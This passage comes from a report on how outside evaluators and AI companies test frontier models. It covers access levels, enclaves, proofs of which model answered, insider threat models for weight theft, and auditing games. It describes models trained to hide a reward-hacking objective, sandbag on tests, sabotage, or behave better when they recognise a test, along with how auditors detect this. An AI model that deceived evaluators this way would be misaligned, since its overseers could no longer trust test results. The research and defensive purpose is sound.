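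Permission to alter the model's internals has the most "high" risk ratings. Hurel and colleagues conclude that prompts and test data carry the lowest overall risk, but their ratings make settings look safer, since the settings row is the only one without a "high". The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Most of the incidents they cite did not involve evaluators. The closest case is LLaMA, whose weights leaked after Meta had distributed them to approved outside researchers. The matrix can therefore help a company decide which risks to guard against, but not estimate how often evaluators cause leaks.

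Hurel and colleagues borrow the labels AL1 to AL3 but apply them differently. They place the raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. Hurel and colleagues also include the weights in AL3, while Charnock and colleagues do not list them at any level. If an evaluator reports that she had "AL2 access", readers need to know which definition she is using.

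Under the RUSI proposals, the company would first assess the security of the evaluator's organisation and screen its staff. It would give her only the access the agreed test requires, and contracts would cover the use of intellectual property and the destruction of data. During the evaluation, the company would require a hardware security key for each login, log her sessions, and look for unusual patterns in her queries. Afterwards, her credentials would expire automatically, and a checklist would help staff find any accounts still open.

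Most of these are ordinary security measures, and automatic expiry is an inexpensive way to address lingering access, which the matrix rates as a high risk in three rows. However, one proposal could weaken outside scrutiny. Evaluators would have to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours, but no listed control would require the developer to tell a regulator. The list does include legal protection for good-faith research.

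### Supervised rooms and devices

The simplest way to show an outside evaluator secret material is to have her read it on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues mention document review rooms, escorts, temporary accounts, and bans on connecting visitors' devices to the network. Inspectors and auditors in finance and medicine already work under such rules.

A supervised room suits training records, incident reports and other documents that a company would never send out. It stops an evaluator from copying a file but not from remembering what she reads. She also cannot be sure that the files are complete, because the company chooses them. To find out what is missing, she needs to be able to ask for documents by name and question the people who wrote them.

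### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The hardware can sign a record of the program loaded in the enclave, which lets someone elsewhere check it. A company could put its model weights into an enclave, and an evaluator could add tests. Once both had approved the program, it would run the tests and release only the agreed results. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents related tools as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

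The signed record shows which program ran, but not that the program was a good test. A badly chosen set of results could still give away secrets. Both parties also have to trust the maker of the hardware. Hurel and colleagues warn of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from physical traces such as a computation's timing. According to Charnock and colleagues, everyone involved must also be online at the same time, and privacy tools of this kind probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale.

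### Publishing a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the contents. A company that withholds a report could publish the report's hash immediately. If the report came out years later, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had not altered the text.

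Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private AI computing, describes a more flexible version, called a hash tree, for checking model weights piece by piece. The same method could work for a redacted report of, say, eight pages. The company releasing the report adds a random number to each page, so that nobody can confirm a guess about its contents, and calculates a hash for each one. It combines the eight hashes in pairs to make four new hashes, then two, then one, and publishes the last. It can later release page 5 with its random number and three of the other hashes, which are enough for anyone to check that the page belongs to the original report without seeing the other seven pages.

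A hash shows that a particular text existed by a particular date, but not that the text is true. A company could publish hashes of two contradictory reports and later reveal the more convenient one, or reveal neither. An evaluator who has read the report in a supervised room can prevent some of this by recording its hash herself, because a court or regulator that later obtained the report could check that it was the version she had seen.

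### Proofs of which model replied

An evaluator may test one version of a model while customers get another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change considerably during a 20-day evaluation. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, proving which version is running is technically feasible and commercially useful. A company could use such proofs to detect tampering by its own staff, and outsiders could use them to check whether an evaluation still applies.

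Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The AI company first publishes a commitment, a mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights. For each reply, it can then generate a zkSNARK, a short proof that it carried out a computation correctly. Anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights. If an evaluator checks the replies in her tests, and customers later check theirs against the same fingerprint, they know that the same model produced both.

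The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that preparing the fingerprint, which covers roughly 16 million requests, took about 39 minutes. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Generating the proof took about 72 times as much work per graphics processor as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load.

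A company would only have to prove which model wrote a sample of its replies. If customers chose one reply in 1,000 at random, after receiving it, the proofs would add about 7% to the company's normal work. A company that had secretly switched models for many of its replies would still risk getting caught.

A more basic obstacle is that FlashProve works with a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. AI companies normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and small differences in rounding can change the next word. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's preferred words, and none matched completely. A company would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number version or accept a looser check with a weaker guarantee.

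The software's security is also incomplete. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify important properties of the protocol. But Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that its paper, the verified protocol and the working code match. Clubic's *Anthropic développe un système pour prouver l’identité des modèles d’IA* adds that Anthropic lists possible information leaks, slow speed and support for only some types of model among the problems still to solve. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

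Proofs that each leak a little about a model's weights are a particular concern for closed models. *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system that would expose a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so its designers recommend the current version for auditing open models. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a design in which secrecy does not weaken as the number of proofs grows.

Even a perfect proof would only identify the model behind a reply. It would not show whether the model was safe or whether the company had removed the filters around it. An outsider also could not use it to discover a more powerful model that the company was running internally, because that model would never send her a reply.

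### Keeping the tests secret from the company

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, including their test questions. A company that knows the questions could train its model to answer them well or adjust its filters to block those prompts. It might also train on them by accident if the evaluator's queries ended up in its training data. In any of these cases, the model would pass without becoming any safer. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne. Its title calls mutual privacy "necessary for effective external evaluation" of proprietary systems.

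Evaluators normally have no such privacy when they test a closed model. They send their prompts to the company's servers, and the company can read them. Some of the RUSI proposals add to the problem, because staff who log an evaluator's sessions and review her queries for signs of theft will also see her tests. The company has a legitimate reason to look, since an evaluator could copy the model by collecting large numbers of replies.

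A company could monitor only the number and timing of queries, and read the queries themselves only if something looked wrong. It could also promise in the contract not to keep the prompts or train on them, though the evaluator would have trouble verifying this. She can protect herself to some extent by holding back part of her test and using it only on the final version of the model. If the model does much better on the questions the company has already seen than on the ones she held back, she has reason to suspect that the company trained on them.

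FlashProve does not solve this problem, since the company still needs the prompt to run the model. An evaluator who publishes a hash of her questions beforehand can show that she did not change them after seeing the results, but the hash does not hide the test from the company. Of the methods described here, only an enclave could keep both the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the company.

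After release, an evaluator can also test a model through an ordinary customer account under another name, so the company does not know which queries are hers. This limits her to black-box access and may break the company's terms of service.

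## Threat models: how insiders could take weights or methods

Some employees need more access than any of these proposals would give an outside evaluator, because somebody has to train the model, store its weights and copy them to new data centres. To limit what those employees could take, a company needs a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. The RAND Corporation has published two. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers the theft of weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to methods.

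### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matches each grade to a security level (SL). A system at SL3, for example, should be likely to stop attackers of grades 1 to 3.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
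| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months; insiders have less, but start with access | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders in its third category of attacker, alongside criminal syndicates, because it judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but she already has access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND's security level 2 (SL2) doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

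SL3 does not cover every insider either. A capable state can train someone before she applies for a job at the company and back her with its resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss planted employees at SL4 and say they remain difficult to detect even there. So if a company says it protects a model against insiders, it matters whether it means an unhappy employee acting alone or an agent of a foreign intelligence service.

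In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Companies would first have to develop some of the necessary equipment and would probably need help from national security agencies.

### How the weights could leave

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are ordinary computer security problems: running unauthorised code, misusing somebody's login, defeating the system that checks permissions, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a less protected copy. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model by collecting its replies. The other four are intercepting signals or reaching isolated networks, entering buildings, compromising suppliers, and human intelligence, which means getting help from people inside.

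Insiders are a danger in many of these categories because an employee may know where spare copies are kept or which door stays unlocked. RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent network security, for example, can still lose its weights to someone it failed to vet.

An employee does not have to be disloyal to be a risk, and RAND attributes much of insider risk to mistakes and carelessness. An outsider can also win an employee's help by hiding who he is and inventing a story that suits her beliefs. RAND's examples are an employee who thinks her company should be more open and one who thinks AI is advancing too fast. Someone who wants to expose a safety problem could give material to a foreign intelligence service while believing she was helping the public. She has less reason to trust a stranger if her company takes such concerns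 seriously. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among their level 2 measures against insider threats.

### Fewer people, two approvals and more monitoring

RAND's main measure against insiders at SL3 is to let employees use the weights without being able to read them. Customers already use models this way, but researchers often want to run their own programs on a model. If even a harmless-looking function reads a single weight, an employee could run it repeatedly until she had them all.

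RAND suggests several ways around this. Staff could use only functions that the security team has approved. They could run any program on a server that limits how much data comes out. Or they could work freely in a room with an isolated network, provided nobody carries electronic devices in or out.

RAND would also cap the number of people with each kind of access at 100 for the server with limited output, 50 for the isolated network, and 20 for copying the weights. Nobody would have permanent access. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted access limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

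RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal mechanisms) breaks the SL3 rules because it gives users full access to the weights. A company that enforced SL3 without replacing those tools would make it harder for its researchers to look inside a model for signs of deception.

To prevent one employee from acting alone, SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. It also requires several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy of the weights.

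The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse shows how a two-person rule interacts with limits on the number of people with access. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights. If any of 20 people can make a copy alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 18%. If a copy requires two of the 20, the chance that at least two are willing is about 1.7%, and they would still have to find each other. For 100 people, the figures are 63% and 26%. On these assumptions, a company with 100 authorised people and a two-person rule is more likely to have enough willing thieves to make a copy than one with 20 people and no such rule.

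The rule gives less protection if the second person approves requests without reading them. RAND also stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for instance with a command that forces a change through.

Monitoring covers what people do with the access they have. At SL2, the company keeps a record of every sensitive action. At SL3, staff also check samples of the data going in and out, and software looks for unusual amounts or patterns. The company tells employees it monitors them, in the hope of deterring misuse.

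RAND recommends an insider-threat programme with background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Employees also learn how to report suspicious behaviour. In support, RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. But this figure covers only employees who were caught. It also doesn't show how many innocent employees behaved the same way, so a company cannot use it to estimate how many reports would be false alarms.

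At SL4, the company occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets its investors. At SL5, it supervises everyone who enters the place where it stores the weights. It has two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

### Limits on outgoing data

Limits on outgoing data work because a large model's weights take up so much space. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has one terabyte (1 TB) of weights. The table compares the times needed to send these weights and a 100-character sentence.

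| Speed of the connection | Weights (1 TB) | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | A ten-thousandth of a second |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | About one second |

An employee who found a connection of 10 gigabits a second could take the weights in minutes. At 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take 12 days, during which security staff could notice it. At 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example of a limit for a server on which researchers can run their own programs, the theft would be too slow to be worthwhile.

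RAND's other examples are less strict. It suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, and also mentions a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each of perhaps 50 researchers. Under that quota, one researcher would need 83 years to take a 1-terabyte file, but all 50 together could take 600 gigabytes, or 60% of the file, in a year. A company that chose these quotas would still need an overall limit, or would have to trust that very few of the 50 would work together.

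A thief may not need the whole file, because a model can still work fairly well with only four bits per weight, and part of some models may be useful on its own. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. For the 1 TB model, that means 100 GB. One researcher could take that much in a little over eight years, and 50 working together could take it in two months.

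The experts argued heatedly over these limits, which some thought extremely useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate work, and others thought ineffective and very disruptive.

None of these limits would protect a method that fits in one sentence. An employee could remember it, and the server that would take 285 years to release the weights could release it in a second.

### Why methods are harder to contain

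A company can keep all copies of its weights on a few servers, but its methods exist in code, documents, chat messages, presentations and people's memories, often all at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include among these methods improvements to how a company refines a model after its main training and runs it for customers. Writing down a method can take anywhere from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code.

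Even very valuable methods can be easy to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. An idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Methods can be very valuable to a competitor. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. A thief who takes a training method can improve every model they train afterwards, but only if they have the computers, data and engineers to use it. This makes stolen methods most useful to a rival company or a state.

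Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. They carried over 38, some with substantial changes, and added six that matter more when the secret is an idea:

- former employees who take their knowledge with them
- people who draw information out of staff in conversation
- surveillance from outside the company's premises
- surveillance from inside them
- someone reading a screen over an employee's shoulder
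- tampering with training data so that a model later reveals secrets

A company can defend against the first of these threats only by trying to limit what an employee learns and reminding her of her obligations when she leaves.

The experts consulted for the study ranked human intelligence gathering as the greatest threat, and were especially concerned that employees might accidentally give something away in casual conversation or at a conference. They rated some attacks as feasible even for amateurs, because these rely on the company's own mistakes, such as exposed passwords. An AI coding assistant with access to much of a company's code could also show an employee part of a project that she has no permission to see.

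The five levels for methods correspond to the same five grades of attacker. They add to the protection of the weights, because someone with the weights can work out some of the methods used to create them. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

### What need-to-know rules cost research

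Compartmentalisation, the central measure for protecting methods, applies the need-to-know rule to separate groups of information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose a company's training data. Another team has a secret method for training models with much less computing power, and Dr Chen needs to know how the method's efficiency depends on the data.

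At level 1, an employee who needs part of another team's recipe can log in and read all of it, and so can anyone who steals an employee's password. At level 2, her manager asks the other team, which sends her a summary of the part she needs.

At level 3, each project has a codeword and its own secrecy agreement. When someone requests information about a recipe, a colleague with access to it writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the request, each project has its own encryption keys, and the requester's copy of the summary contains a marker that would identify it if it leaked.

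At level 5, Dr Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator who is not allowed to see the technical content. Two people write the summary in a secure building, a security officer reviews it, and it reaches her on a storage device under a two-person rule.

Each successive level reduces what a thief could learn by taking over Dr Chen's account, but also what she can learn herself. From level 2 onwards, she depends on someone else's summary and cannot check whether it omits something important. This is a particular problem for safety because few people outside the team that wrote the recipe could notice if it also taught models to mislead their testers. A safety researcher investigating the problem might need details from several teams, yet at level 3 the monitoring software treats requests to many teams as a possible sign of spying.

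The higher levels also affect employees' private lives. At level 4, staff with access to methods need approval for some international travel, and those with access to the most sensitive methods must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. At level 5, staff cannot work on these methods remotely, and some may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some of these measures could take years to prepare and might require government support.

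The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the cost in particular organisations. Experts from the intelligence world mostly thought advanced physical security, such as shielded rooms, was essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary computer security doubted that it was necessary or worth the money.

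### Expert judgement behind the levels

Both studies rely on expert judgement. For its study of weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed with each kind of attack against an average technology company with basic security. RAND combined their answers into a rough average and discarded claims that known cases contradicted.

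Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, half in person and half in writing. The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. Three participants specialized in human intelligence attacks and one had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how spies work than how much the rules would slow researchers down.

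RAND supported its list of attacks with many real cases, mostly from outside AI. These cases show that an attack can work, but not how often it succeeds or how much a given measure would reduce the danger. The true risk may be greater than the scores suggest. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. If they are right, outsiders cannot check the best evidence for strict secrecy because it is not public.

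Agreement was stronger on the lower levels than on the higher ones. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 would be enough against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Reading a company's claim

Some companies had published security commitments before RAND's study of weights. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Such policies tie a company's precautions to how dangerous a model is, and often define their levels by the attackers the company wants to stop. In 2024, RAND found that the policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures, and offered its own levels as a rough blueprint.

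RAND did not intend its levels as a complete standard or a system for checking compliance. A company that claims to meet SL3 is giving its own opinion unless somebody independent has examined its security. A company can meet SL2 without being protected against insiders, and a claim about the security of its weights does not cover its methods.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers have probably already adopted the measures for levels 1 and 2, though they don't base this on an inspection. Neither level is designed to stop a determined insider.

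## Experiments: what auditors find with more and with less access

Rules that keep employees away from a model's weights also keep auditors away from them. How much this harms an audit depends on how much the auditors miss that they would have found with more access. Researchers have tried to measure this with auditing games, in which a red team trains a model to have a particular fault and auditors who don't know what the fault is try to identify it.

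### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed this method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) and had four teams of people investigate the same model. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's replies during training.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes how the original researchers trained the model to have its objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 habits that reward models supposedly favour, such as recommending films or giving a country's population in brackets. They then trained it to use these habits while hiding why, and finally to avoid admitting its objective under hostile questioning. In the replication, the model also adopted habits that the researchers had deliberately left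 out of the practice examples, which suggests that it had learned to please the grader in general rather than follow a list.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The count alone can't show how much access contributed, because the paper doesn't list each team's tools, teams differ in skill, and there were only four.

One tool the auditors used was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into separate features that researchers can try to label. The auditors' version had been trained on the same invented documents as the model, so an outside evaluator would have needed the company's training documents as well as the model's activations to build it.

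Black-box methods could also reveal the model's objective. When auditors made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the graders' flaws. When they made it continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% did. At those rates, an auditor who took 20 samples would have a 21% chance of getting at least one revealing answer with the first method and a 91% chance with the second, but would still have to recognise it.

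Neither method worked in the replication, which used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. After the final stage of training, the model revealed almost nothing. A sparse autoencoder showed one feature that was active where the model exploited the grader's flaws, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an audit and were unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the objective. How well a black-box method works can therefore depend on training details that an outside auditor doesn't know.

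People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an Anthropic team avoided this problem by having AI agents replay the original game. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a training-data search engine, both of which would require AL3 access, were key to winning.

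The team had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be too high. And the agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not, which makes them an imperfect guide to the tools human auditors need.

### Deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by the UK AI Security Institute with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, set auditors a harder problem. The auditors had to distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from harmless ones, so they could lose by flagging a harmless model as well as by missing a sandbagging one.

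The red team supplied five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger, and three were harmless. The red team gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditing team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations. It then had 80 more, when it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the auditing team's estimates of the chance that each model was underperforming on purpose.

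| Model | What it did | Estimate before fine-tuning | Estimate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly before they were able to fine-tune them, and two after. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers. The auditors' estimates may be exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to win.

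Before fine-tuning, the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They were right to suspect Oak, but they suspected it more strongly on a reasoning test than on the hacking test it was failing on purpose. Yew was a copy of a small, harmless model that the auditors were using for comparison, but it had been padded to look larger. They expected a larger model to do better, so they found its mistakes suspicious.

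Most of these errors came from reading transcripts and changing prompts. The probes indicated deception in Cedar on many tests, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the results. They had some reason for doubt, because Baobab's double negatives also set the probes off, and the probes did not work on Oak at all.

Fine-tuning on one correct answer was more useful. It restored Cedar's full performance. The auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking test by 35 percentage points. It also raised harmless Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, so a jump in the score does not prove that a model was holding back.

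An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, because she can fine-tune the model and measure the result, whatever the reason for its earlier score. Fine-tuning is part of AL2, so the most useful technique in this experiment required less than full white-box access. But fine-tuning needs correct answers to train on, and these may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

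The experiment didn't compare kinds of access on equal terms. The red team could train its models to evade black-box checks but not white-box detectors. When the auditors were allowed to fine-tune, they also got 80 more hours with the same models. In a 40-hour trial game with simpler models, the auditors caught one of two underperforming models by reading transcripts, came to moderately suspect the other through prompting, and made no false accusations.

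Auditing is easier when a model does not hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models.

### Dozens of models and AI auditors

For *AuditBench*, a broader comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

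The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 conditions, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. At the end of each audit it could make 10 guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. This standard is generous, because a company could hardly act on a report with one true accusation and nine false ones.

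| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a black-box prompting tool that the agent operated itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
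| Steering the model's activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Black-box tools performed best, but only when a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts. When the agent was given the text completion tool on its own, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of its attempts. The result of comparing black-box and white-box access can therefore depend on how well the researchers set up each tool.

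White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. One of the easier models had a planted scepticism about proposed AI regulations. The agent identified it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this, but with one black-box tool it did so in nearly every attempt.

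Steering towards honesty did worse than chat alone because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. In other cases the evidence was good but the agent misread it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features connected with competitive programming, and the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such evidence.

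### What an internal reading can add

A white-box tool's apparent success can also mislead if the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models that explained their own decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all.

Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from 10 pieces of information. A hidden rule used one to four of those pieces. An AI auditor saw 10 of the model's decisions, received at most one kind of extra evidence, and predicted the model's decisions in 90 new cases.

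| Evidence | Accuracy, no explanations trained in | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching (white-box) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features (white-box) | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus circuit tracing (white-box) | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

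Reading the model's explanations worked best when they were true. When they were false or absent, the best method was relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each piece of information affected the decision. The other white-box tools mostly showed which information the model was processing, whether or not it affected the decision.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal reading can add. For an auditor who makes the best possible use of her evidence:

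0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the amount of information the reading gives about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's earlier decisions, its explanations and the new case. If I is zero, the reading cannot help. The gain is never negative for a perfect auditor, because she can ignore a useless reading, but *AuditBench* shows that real auditors may fail to ignore one.

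Even relevance patching added only about four to six points. When the rule used four pieces of information, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above chance. A coding agent spent about 25 hours and $600 testing 78 ways to improve the auditor, but raised accuracy by only another one or two points. These models were tiny and their rules artificial, which should have made the task easier than a real audit, but the auditor could not choose its own questions, as a real auditor would.

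Black-box auditors miss some faults. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors never detected a model's planted loyalty unless they already knew whom it served. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), a white-box method often found substantial bias in a model's decisions where a standard black-box test found little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias. This supports the white-box result, but it also means that a better black-box test could have found the bias without access to the model's internals.

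### Evaluation awareness

In all these games, the planted fault could appear during the audit. A model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test would be harder to catch. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and adapt its behaviour. Researchers call it verbalised if the model mentions the test in its chain of thought, and unverbalised if only its activations reveal it.

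Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) argued that evaluation awareness was making black-box results less reliable. If a deceptive model can recognise a test, its good behaviour during the test is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers. The problem may grow, since more capable models should be better at recognising tests and hiding that they have done so.

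Apollo Research had met this problem when testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes its conclusion. Early testing found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Fewer such remarks would not necessarily be reassuring, because the model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning them, as Anthropic acknowledges in its report on the model, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

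The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers changed the reasoning themselves and saw an effect in both directions, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between the remarks and good behaviour.

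Researchers can also try to reduce evaluation awareness inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how to do this with six open-weight models, using a method called steering. The researchers record a model's activations during real conversations and during tests, then calculate a direction, a list of numbers that represents the difference between the two. As the model runs, they add a multiple of this direction to its activations to make it more or less likely to treat the situation as a test.

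Real conversations and test questions also differ in subject and style, so the direction may capture those differences instead. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) provides a partial check. Steering made a small Llama model worse at distinguishing tests from real use and only modestly reduced its accuracy on other tasks. Steering also affected three related tasks, and adding random directions of the same strength produced none of those effects.

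Anthropic used steering on Claude Opus 4.6 and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. An outside evaluator who sees only the unsteered model would miss that increase.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to the unedited chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a company steers its models during its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, they should get whatever access the company's internal evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works equally well.

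Much of this list is grey-box access. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning but not to see its activations. A company could also offer a steered version of its model through an ordinary interface without revealing its activations or weights. An evaluator would then have to trust that the company had steered it properly.

The case for giving evaluators access to activations rests on unverbalised awareness of being tested, which they can't find in the chain of thought. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which found verbalised awareness at a rate of 0.8% and unverbalised awareness at 6.5%. But estimates vary widely. A different method, which translates activations into words, found unverbalised signs of awareness in 16% of cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on the model, gives about 29% for the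 main set of behavioural tests. These estimates come from different methods and tests, and nobody has a confirmed count to check them against.

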